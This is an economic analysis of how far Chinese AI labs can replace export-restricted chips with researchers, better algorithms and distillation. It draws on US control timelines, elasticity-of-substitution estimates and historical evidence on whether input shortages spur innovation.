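# Substitution among AI inputs when one input is restricted

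## AI inputs, chip controls and the meaning of substitution

Substitution among AI inputs means using more of one input to AI development to make up for a shortage of another. Interest in it comes mostly from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers have kept releasing models that come within months of the best American ones. Their progress so far and their ability to keep pace under tighter restrictions both depend on how well other inputs can replace chips.

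### What goes into a model

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips of a stated type, such as Nvidia's H100. Algorithms are the methods that turn this work into a capable model. For example, a network that sends each word through only some of its parts can reach the same quality with fewer operations. Data are what the model learns from, such as web pages or mathematics problems with checked answers. Developers also need people, including engineers who can keep ten thousand chips working together for weeks without a crash ruining the training run. Existing models are also an input to new ones. A developer can train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (distillation), or start from an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone may download.

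Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into making a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, as when a lab trains two small models with different recipes to see which one to use in a large run. Inference compute runs the finished model, so every chatbot answer uses some chip time. The same chips can often do all three kinds of work, so a lab that is short of chips has to choose among them, and research is delayed if serving customers takes up most of the chips.

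Economists call two inputs gross substitutes if, when the price of one rises, buyers shift to the other so strongly that the first input's share of their spending falls. Gas and electricity for heating houses come close to this, at least over the years it takes to replace boilers. Two inputs are gross complements if the shift is so weak that the first input's share of spending rises. For example, a delivery firm that cannot get more vans can still hire more drivers and send the vans out at night, but another driver adds nothing once every van runs around the clock.

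Gross complements therefore allow some substitution, up to a ceiling set by the scarce input. Gross substitutes have no such ceiling, because enough of the plentiful input can make up for the shortage of the other. An export control acts like a very steep rise in the price of chips, and it will be much more restrictive in the long run if chips and researchers are like vans and drivers than if they are like gas and electricity.

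### Leakage, overtaking and serving

Smuggling chips or renting them abroad is leakage rather than substitution, because the lab still gets the restricted input. A lab that rewrites its training code to need half as many chips has substituted algorithms and engineering time for compute. The two can look alike from outside, since both end in a good model from a country that supposedly lacks chips, but they call for different responses. Better enforcement reduces leakage but does not stop labs from writing more efficient code. Chips that the rules permit are supply that the restriction left in place, so using them is neither leakage nor substitution.

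*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides capabilities differently, into homegrown ones, which rest on domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The US-derived group includes smuggled compute, distillation from American models, espionage, returning researchers and purchased training environments (practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error). This division is useful for asking what Washington could cut off. It is less useful for studying substitution, because it groups smuggling, which brings in more chips, with distillation, which reduces the need for them.

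Matching a rival's last model is also a different task from overtaking its next one. A follower knows that the existing model can be built, can often read how, and can collect its outputs as training data. It has none of these advantages with a model that nobody has built yet. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 reviewed the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published for its Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but beat the higher-rated Claude Fable 5 on only 12. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model, and was still 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on a separate index. Substitution that is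 good enough for matching an existing model may not be good enough for overtaking the next one, and nearly all the evidence from China concerns matching.

A shortage of compute may limit how many people and firms can use a country's best model while barely affecting the model's quality. A model is trained once, after which the chips can be used for other work, but serving it takes chips every day, and twice as many users need roughly twice as many chips. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the American frontier. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent then hurried to buy Nvidia chips so that their data centres could run DeepSeek's models. Limits on use could hurt China more than a low place in the rankings, because Chinese authorities, according to the same paper, seem to judge success in AI by how widely it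 spreads through the economy.

### US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The rules changed often enough that "the chip controls" means something different in almost every year.

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, effectively barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment. The limit caught chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, which it could still sell.
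- October 2023: BIS dropped link speed from the test, and the H800 fell under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, with much less processing power but fast memory, which suits inference better than training. Brookings puts Nvidia's income from the H20 in China at $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that also covered certain model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it, including the category for weights, in November 2026.
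- April 2025: The Commerce Department stopped H20 sales, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department reversed itself. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security, and Nvidia ceased to make it.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is more capable than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case, and the arrangement added a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way.
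- May 2026: The Commerce Department had by now cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among them.
- November 2026: Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, in the same week in which a new rule from BIS (2026) took aim at Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in third countries.

### Where H200 sales stand

Few H200s reached mainland Chinese data centres after the United States allowed their export. Brookings counted no sales by mid-May 2026. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional committee that shipments had begun but were "very few" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent. By then China was issuing its own import licences case by case. Most of each company's American allowance, thought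 to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) both reported this. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, roughly a tenth of the supposed allowance, and that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong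 because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion spread over that many chips is $4,000 each, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of that stock does not yet count as sold or the estimate is too high.

In December 2026, Chinese labs lack Blackwell chips because of American export controls and H200s largely because of Chinese policy. According to Brookings, Chinese officials adopted this policy because they learned from the H20 affair that the US can withdraw its permission, and because they will accept somewhat weaker models now in exchange for a strong domestic chip industry later. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicted that the January decision would ease the Chinese shortage for a time without slowing the push for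 domestic chips. The push has continued, but the shortage has eased only slightly. Some of the scarcity that Chinese labs now work around is therefore due to Chinese policy, so the evidence from 2026 does not show the effect of American controls alone.

### The gap to be explained

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single score for model capability. In its main comparison of the United States and China, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

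This kind of lag is the time between the first American model reaching a given score and the first Chinese model reaching it. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores about 147. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scores 145, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scores just under 145. By these scores, neither had quite caught up with o3 after about seven months. But the scores are uncertain by at least two points in either direction, so one could also call the models level, and the lag in months is less certain than it appears.

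The seven-month gap is surprisingly small given the difference in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that xAI's Grok 3, announced a month later, took nearly ninety times as many. The two models have almost the same score. This comparison favors R1, which reasons at length before it answers and so shifts some compute from training to inference, and xAI may have used its chips less efficiently than other developers. It may be fairer to compare Kimi K2 Thinking, at 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, with OpenAI's GPT-5, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵. GPT-5 scores five points higher and used about sixteen times the training compute. Substitution and leakage together have to explain how Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier with training runs more than ten times smaller.

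Newer estimates of the lag are mostly lower. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this gap is a usable proxy for the lag between countries over a short period. A Mozilla report from September, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also put the lag at four months. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, naming export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. All of these figures fall within Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months. Seven months still seems a reasonable working figure, though it is probably a little high for the middle of 2026.

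Some analysts prefer to measure the gap between Chinese and US AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall in performance at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and between 10% and 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. These percentages shrink when a benchmark becomes too easy for all the models, so they are a poor guide to whether China is catching up.

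Measuring the gap in months has a related weakness, because the result depends on how fast the leader is improving. In early 2026, a four-month lag corresponded to eight points on Epoch AI's index. The top American score rose from about 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 154 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, roughly ten or eleven points a year. At that pace, eight points would have meant a lag of about nine months. If the scale stayed the same between the two comparisons, much of the apparent catching up in 2026 may reflect faster progress by the leading American models rather than a narrower gap in capability.

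A lag between released models also doesn't measure what labs keep to themselves or how many users each country can serve. It doesn't show what Chinese labs would have built with unlimited chips, which we would need to know to say how much the controls set them back. Tilmanr and Schaeffer raise the opposite case, asking how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. The same seven-month lag today could come from a follower that relies mainly on the leader's outputs, and would slow down too, or from one that has replaced the missing chips with its own research, and would keep advancing.

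## How far researchers can replace compute

A lab that cannot buy enough chips can look for methods that need fewer. But the search also uses chips, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. How well research can make up for missing chips therefore depends partly on how quickly a lab with many researchers but little compute for experiments can improve its algorithms.

### Research as a product of compute and labour

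Economists often describe such a trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For AI research, it is

$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

K is the compute that a lab uses for research, L is the labour of its researchers, and F is the research effort that the two produce together. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by about σ percent. (The same number also governs which input innovation favours in the economist Daron Acemoglu's theory.)

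The inputs are gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1 the formula would involve dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ). At 0 the inputs are perfect complements, and a lab short of compute gains nothing from extra researchers.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights (γ = 0.5) and K and L both start at 1, so F is also 1. The lab then loses compute but wants to keep its research effort at 1. The table shows how much labour it would need.

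| σ | Labour needed if compute halves | Labour needed if compute falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.62 | about 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | no amount suffices | no amount suffices |

At σ = 0.5, research effort as a share of its original level can never exceed twice the share of compute that remains. If a lab loses half its compute, doubling its staff brings research effort to 0.8 of the old level, and further hiring can bring it close to that level but never all the way. If the lab keeps only a tenth of its compute, research effort can't exceed 0.2 of the old level, however many people it hires.

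The high value of σ, 2.58, implies that a lab with no compute could maintain its research output with 3.1 times the staff, which is absurd for a field that works by training models. So even if 2.58 is right for moderate changes, it can't hold for very large ones.

How many researchers it takes to replace lost compute also depends on the weight given to each input. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) assumes σ = 1 and gives computing capital a weight of only 0.20, derived from the payroll share of American research organisations. With those values, a lab could offset a tenfold loss of compute with 1.8 times the staff. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute at about two thirds of research spending at frontier AI companies. With that weight and the same σ, offsetting a halving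 of compute would take four times as many researchers, and offsetting a tenfold cut would take a hundred times as many. The second weight seems much closer to that of a large AI lab today, since the first comes from 2017 data on research organisations in general.

### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to find out whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI systems that do AI research, but σ also matters to a lab under export controls. Before then, people had borrowed estimates from other industries. The similarly titled essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes 0.7 for capital and labour in American manufacturing. In the equal-weights example, if σ were 0.7, a lab would need 2.7 times as many researchers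 to make up for losing half its compute, and no number of researchers could make up for losing nine-tenths of it.

Research effort is hard to observe, so Whitfill and Wu looked at what companies buy. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the amount of research it wants to do. The mix then follows relative prices:

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)=\sigma\ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)+\text{constant}$$

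Here w is the wage, r is the price of a unit of compute, and σ is the slope of the line. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and σ is 2.58, companies will use six times as much compute per employee, and their spending on compute will triple relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, they will use only 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and their spending on it will fall relative to wages.

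Their data consist of 27 firm-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook and training compute from Epoch AI. Wages came from company accounts where available, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the chips each company was probably using at the time. They compared each company with itself over the years, so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the result. This gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

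They then tried a second version, because larger models may need larger experiments. A change that improves a small network can fail in a big one, so a lab that trains bigger models may have to test its ideas at a bigger scale. In this version, K gives way to the number of near-frontier experiments that a lab can afford:

$$E=x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

The factor x represents the ability to extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements.

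### Why the two estimates disagree

In both versions, wages made up a shrinking share of what the companies spent on research, but the two versions price compute differently. The first uses the price of a single operation, which fell steeply relative to wages. It therefore shows companies moving strongly towards an input that was getting cheaper, as they would with substitutes. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew faster than operations became cheaper. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on an input whose relative price is rising are treating it as a complement.

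Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This favours the second version, although adding a variable can also make a bad regression worse.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the sample period and the way compute prices are calculated. It falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when the sample begins in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. At 0.89, researchers and compute would be complements rather than substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar. In the equal-weights example, a lab with a tenth of its compute would need 24 times as many researchers at 0.89, compared with 2.5 times as many at 2.58. The second estimate stays between −0.77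 and 0.13 in every check.

That stability is less reassuring than it sounds, because the research compute figures for every company and year are based on a single ratio. It comes from one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI instead estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest, nine times as much, went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

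If the assumed ratio of research to training compute is wrong by the same factor every year, σ does not change, because the constant in the regression absorbs the error. But σ would change if the true ratio drifted over the decade, and DeepMind in 2014 is unlikely to have divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024. This problem is worse in the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the ratio of experiments to staff changes only when headcount does. The σ near zero is therefore partly a result of the assumption, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

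Both numbers are also hard to apply to China. DeepSeek is the only Chinese company in the sample, and it is included only for 2023 and 2024. The other companies could buy whatever chips they could find and afford, and compute became much cheaper for them over the period. How they responded as compute became more abundant may be a poor guide to what a lab does after a sudden cut.

### Assessments and experiments since 2025

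Later work has not strengthened the case for either estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. It considers the main unknown to be whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also leaves this open. It notes that small experiments may reveal little about what works at frontier scale, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and might learn to do it better.

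*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ for a related trade-off, between human researchers and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli found no direct estimate and treated Whitfill and Wu's two numbers as indirect evidence. His baseline of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, comes from an economic model that relies on aggregate estimates for capital and labour. More than a year after the first attempt to measure σ in AI labs, he was still using a figure borrowed from outside AI research, not far from the 0.7 for manufacturing.

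An experiment could better measure how far researchers can replace compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford to do this at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both labour and experiment compute across teams. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest using AI agents in place of the human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

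The survey would probably not settle much. In the equal-weights example, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and few managers could judge their own labs precisely enough to tell these apart. A tenfold increase in compute would multiply research effort by 4.6 if σ is 2.58 and by 1.8 if it is 0.5, so a useful test needs large differences in compute. To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the test would also have to vary the size of the model the teams are trying to improve.

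The closest study to such an experiment so far concerns the quality of researchers rather than their number. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight AI research problems for 20 language models and 24 human experts, with up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 for each attempt. A separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so the participants only chose experiments and interpreted the results. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

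So better judgement about which experiments to run can replace some compute, and measuring labour by headcount misses this. But the saving is in hours on one chip, which is different from needing fewer chips at once. The tasks were also small enough to run on one H100, so they don't show whether small experiments are a good guide to frontier models.

### What each answer means for a lab short of chips

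If σ is around 2.58, a lab could mostly make up for a shortage of research compute by hiring. With the two inputs weighted equally, a lab that lost half its research compute could keep up its research with about 60% more researchers of the same quality. Chip controls would then do little to slow the search for better algorithms, although the lab would still be short of compute for training and serving its models.

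If σ is close to zero, hiring more researchers does almost nothing to make up for lost compute, and the lab has to learn more from each experiment. It could get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which raises x. It could also train smaller models. The number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run depends on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute, so a lab that cuts both to a tenth can still run as many experiments near the size of its own, now smaller, models. General efficiency gains, such as those from DeepSeek's engineering, leave this ratio unchanged because they make both kinds of compute more productive by the same factor.

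The progress of Chinese labs doesn't rule out that researchers and compute are perfect complements. Their training runs have been more than ten times smaller than those of their American rivals, and they may have had enough compute to experiment at that size. The shortage of compute would hurt them more if they tried to work at the scale of the largest American models.

A follower can also avoid many experiments by learning from the leader's results. Epoch AI notes that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who finds out what worked can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that Chinese companies also use most of their research and development compute on work other than final training runs, so learning from the leader could save them a lot of compute. The CES formula omits this saving because it covers only a lab's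 own compute and researchers. Even if σ were zero, a follower could stay a few months behind the frontier with little experiment compute.

A σ somewhat below 1 seems the most reasonable guess for now, mainly because the one estimate well above 1 is so fragile. If σ were 0.7 and the two inputs had equal weights, a lab could make up for losing half its research compute by nearly tripling its research staff, but no increase in staff would make up for losing nine tenths.

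## Whether losing an input causes innovation

A shortage of chips limits what a lab can do with its present methods, but it may also push the lab to find better ones. Some critics of export controls think this push is strong enough to make the controls backfire. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes both sides. The analyst Dan Wang concluded that American restrictions had on balance sped up Chinese innovation, while Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, said in 2024 that the controls were working and that Chinese technology was years behind. Economists have debated the general question, which they call induced innovation, since the 1930s, and they now also have data on firms that lost access to imported inputs.

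### Why a scarce input might attract research

The British economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. He used this to explain why so many European inventions had saved labour. Capital had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, so labour had become relatively expensive.

W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and does not care which cost falls. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) treats this as the standard view among economists of the time. If wages rise at a factory, a machine that saves £1,000 of coal a year is still worth as much to the owner as one that saves £1,000 of wages. A firm that can hire freely uses each input until the last unit earns only what it costs, so no input is a better target for research than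 another.

Salter's objection applies less strongly to an embargo. It depends on firms being able to buy as much of each input as they like at the market price, a condition made explicit by the economist William Fellner, whom Rosenberg also cites. A Chinese lab that cannot legally buy a Blackwell chip at any price does not meet this condition. Another chip would be worth much more to the lab than the price Nvidia charges elsewhere, so the lab gains more from a method that frees up a chip than from one that saves that amount in salaries.

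Rosenberg's answer to Salter was that firms cannot search in every direction and tend to work on the most obvious bottleneck. Around 1900, for example, a new steel let cutting tools run at 80 to 100 feet a minute instead of about 20. Existing machine tools could not take the strain, so engineers redesigned almost every part other than the cutting tool. An embargo suddenly creates this kind of bottleneck.

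Whether losing an input causes innovation matters for the claim that controls backfire. A firm can gain from losing an input only if it was not already making the best of its options. A shortage might help such a firm by making it look for easy savings it had overlooked.

### When a shortage steers research toward saving compute

*Factor Prices and Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) models Hicks's idea with profit-seeking inventors. Scarcity raises an input's price and therefore the reward for making it more productive. But an abundant input has more users, so an invention that improves it has a larger market. For example, a company that sells software to speed up a certain chip can charge more per chip if the chip is rare, but has more customers if it is common.

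The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which force wins. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run relation is

$$\frac{N_K}{N_L}=c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

Here K is compute, L is labour and c is a constant. N_K is the level of technology that makes compute more productive, which for AI is roughly algorithmic efficiency. N_L is the level of technology that makes labour more productive, such as tools that let each engineer do more. The table shows how far N_K would shift relative to N_L if compute fell and labour stayed the same. A value of 1 means no shift.

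| σ | Compute halves | Compute falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.2 |

In this model, research shifts towards the input whose share of costs rises. If compute and labour are gross complements (σ below 1), a compute shortage raises compute's share, so research shifts towards saving compute. If they are gross substitutes, the shortage lowers compute's share, and research shifts towards making labour more productive. Both shifts are larger if research on each input builds mainly on earlier research on that input.

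A chip shortage therefore steers research toward saving compute only when compute and labour are complements. The shortage also hurts most in that case, because extra researchers cannot make up for a large loss of chips. The new methods offset only part of the loss. At σ = 0.7, a tenfold cut in compute eventually doubles the productivity of compute relative to that of labour, which leaves the lab with a fifth as much effective compute relative to labour as before. A burst of efficiency research at a lab short of chips is a sign that chips are hard to replace, though it may also show that the lab is coping.

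The model has a fixed number of scientists, so more research on one input means less on the other. The model predicts where research will go but gives no particular reason to expect more of it in total. If an embargo did raise the total, it would have to do so in some other way, for example by prompting the government to pay for more research.

One ban can also affect several pairs of inputs. Compute and researchers are probably complements, based on the rough guess for σ in AI research, but Nvidia chips and Chinese chips are probably substitutes. For the chips, the model predicts that inventors will try to make Chinese chips more useful rather than get more out of the remaining Nvidia chips. Both kinds of research can happen at once.

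### Shortages that hit a whole industry

British cotton mills faced the second kind of shortage, in which the missing input had a close but inferior substitute. In 1860 the southern United States supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton and India 17%. The Civil War broke out the next year, and the Union navy blockaded southern ports. The mills' output fell by as much as half, and they turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and prepare for spinning.

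*Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) compares patents for the three types of machine that mattered most for using Indian cotton with patents for all other cotton-spinning technology. The three types were gins (which separate fibres from seeds), openers and scutchers (which loosen and clean the fibres) and carding machines. Patents for these machines rose sharply, peaked three years into the American Civil War and stayed high for a year or two after it ended. Dobson & Barlow, one of the largest machine makers, went through four gin designs in four years. Waste from spinning Indian cotton fell by 19% to 30% between 1862 and 1868.

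Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected of the more plentiful input. Its relative price recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above the pre-war level until 1874, because the new machines had made it more valuable to the mills. This happened even though Indian cotton was still much more plentiful relative to American cotton than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, whose markets were too small to attract many inventors, stayed relatively cheap.

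Britain's loss of American cotton is unusually clean evidence that losing an input can redirect invention, because the shock was sudden, it came from outside the industry and the British government hardly intervened. Inventors improved the substitute, Indian cotton, which fits Acemoglu's model because the available estimates of σ between Indian and American cotton are well above 1. The industry still suffered a deep depression while they did so. Britain also had a large and innovative textile machinery industry, whereas the controls on China cover advanced chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

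The most detailed evidence that losing inputs increased innovation in modern China comes from a rule that BIS issued in June 2007. The rule restricted exports of certain dual-use (civilian and military) goods if they might end up with the Chinese military. A draft had covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 after a review and controlled the other 59. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only products from the dropped 18, and followed both groups until 2013.

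The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their total imports of these goods fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost US supply. The firms' spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1%, but unrelated patents also rose by 41.6%, which suggests that the firms did more than try to copy the restricted imports. Private firms accounted for most of the response.

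The percentages make these results look more solid than they are. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the effect on R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, though the effects on patents remained significant. Affected firms also became only 3.6 percentage points more likely to do any R&D and 2.8 points more likely to apply for any patent.

The choice of products may also have affected the result. Military usefulness was the main criterion in BIS's review, so the 59 controlled products were probably more useful to the military than the 18 it dropped. If Beijing was putting more money into military technology at the time, some of the measured effect would come from that spending rather than from the American rule. However, R&D and patenting in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2007.

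Domestic suppliers of the controlled goods showed the largest change, with related patents rising 361%, or by 0.07 per supplier per year from a base of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014, seven years after the rule. Some of these firms may have won their customers because they had already innovated, rather than innovating because their customers had lost imports.

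The affected importers' sales also fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group, so the extra R&D had not made up for the lost inputs by 2013.

China's own export restrictions have had similar effects on other countries. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands, China cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) cites a finding by Alfaro and colleagues (2025) that innovation and exports then surged outside China in industries that use a lot of rare earths. Liu and colleagues add that alternative supplies of the metals grew too.

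This case looks more like a policy backfiring than the others do, because the industries both innovated and exported more. But the quotas hit countries whose firms were already technological leaders, and other countries could open mines once the price was high enough. Chinese labs have no comparable alternative to Blackwell chips for now.

### Sanctions on named firms

The 2007 rule restricted products, but BIS can also restrict firms. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology, and BIS refuses licences by default for most Chinese firms on the list. BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year before 2018, but has since added an average of 140 a year.

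In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that listing reduced innovation. They identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a global patent database and compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patenting histories. Listed firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than they otherwise would have. The fall was 14.0% when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them, a common measure of quality.

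The fall in patenting seems to come mainly from broken ties with American inventors. Listed firms that had worked with American co-inventors patented much less afterwards, while those without such ties showed no decline and by some measures patented more. In 2024 Cao and colleagues attributed the fall entirely to firms with earlier American collaborators, but in the revised version Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) attribute it "primarily" to them. Firms that already held many patents suffered less, which suggests that a strong research base gives some protection.

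Albertson and colleagues found that listing also reduced firms' revenue by 58% on average over five years, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The drop in revenue grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. They found no significant effect on profits or solvency, so the firms became much smaller without obviously heading for bankruptcy.

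These estimates are based on only 149 of the more than 1,200 Chinese firms on the list. Each firm needed at least three years of accounts after listing, which leaves out firms that closed quickly or stopped reporting, so the true losses could be larger. They could also be smaller, because a listed firm might move business to a new, unlisted affiliate, which Albertson and colleagues could not track. The firms in the sample averaged about 640 employees before listing, so the results may not apply to a much larger firm such as Huawei.

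Other studies find that listing encourages innovation. Albertson and colleagues cite four that report more patents, higher R&D intensity or better innovation performance among listed firms. R&D intensity usually means R&D spending divided by sales, which makes it misleading here. If a firm loses 58% of its revenue and keeps its R&D budget unchanged, its R&D intensity rises to 2.4 times its previous level without any extra research. Patent counts are not divided by sales, so the reported increases in patents still conflict with the findings of Cao and colleagues.

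### Why the studies disagree

Restricting a product affects research differently from restricting a firm. A firm that can no longer import one component has a specific problem to solve, and it can still buy other American equipment, work with American inventors and sell to its usual customers. Listing a firm cuts it off from nearly all American technology and can also frighten away partners and customers, so it has fewer means of solving such problems. This would explain much of the difference between Liu's results and Cao's.

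Chip controls fall somewhere in between. They restrict a product while leaving most Chinese labs free to read American papers and recruit people trained in the United States. But AI labs also use chips to do their research, whereas British inventors in the 1860s could design a better carding machine without American cotton.

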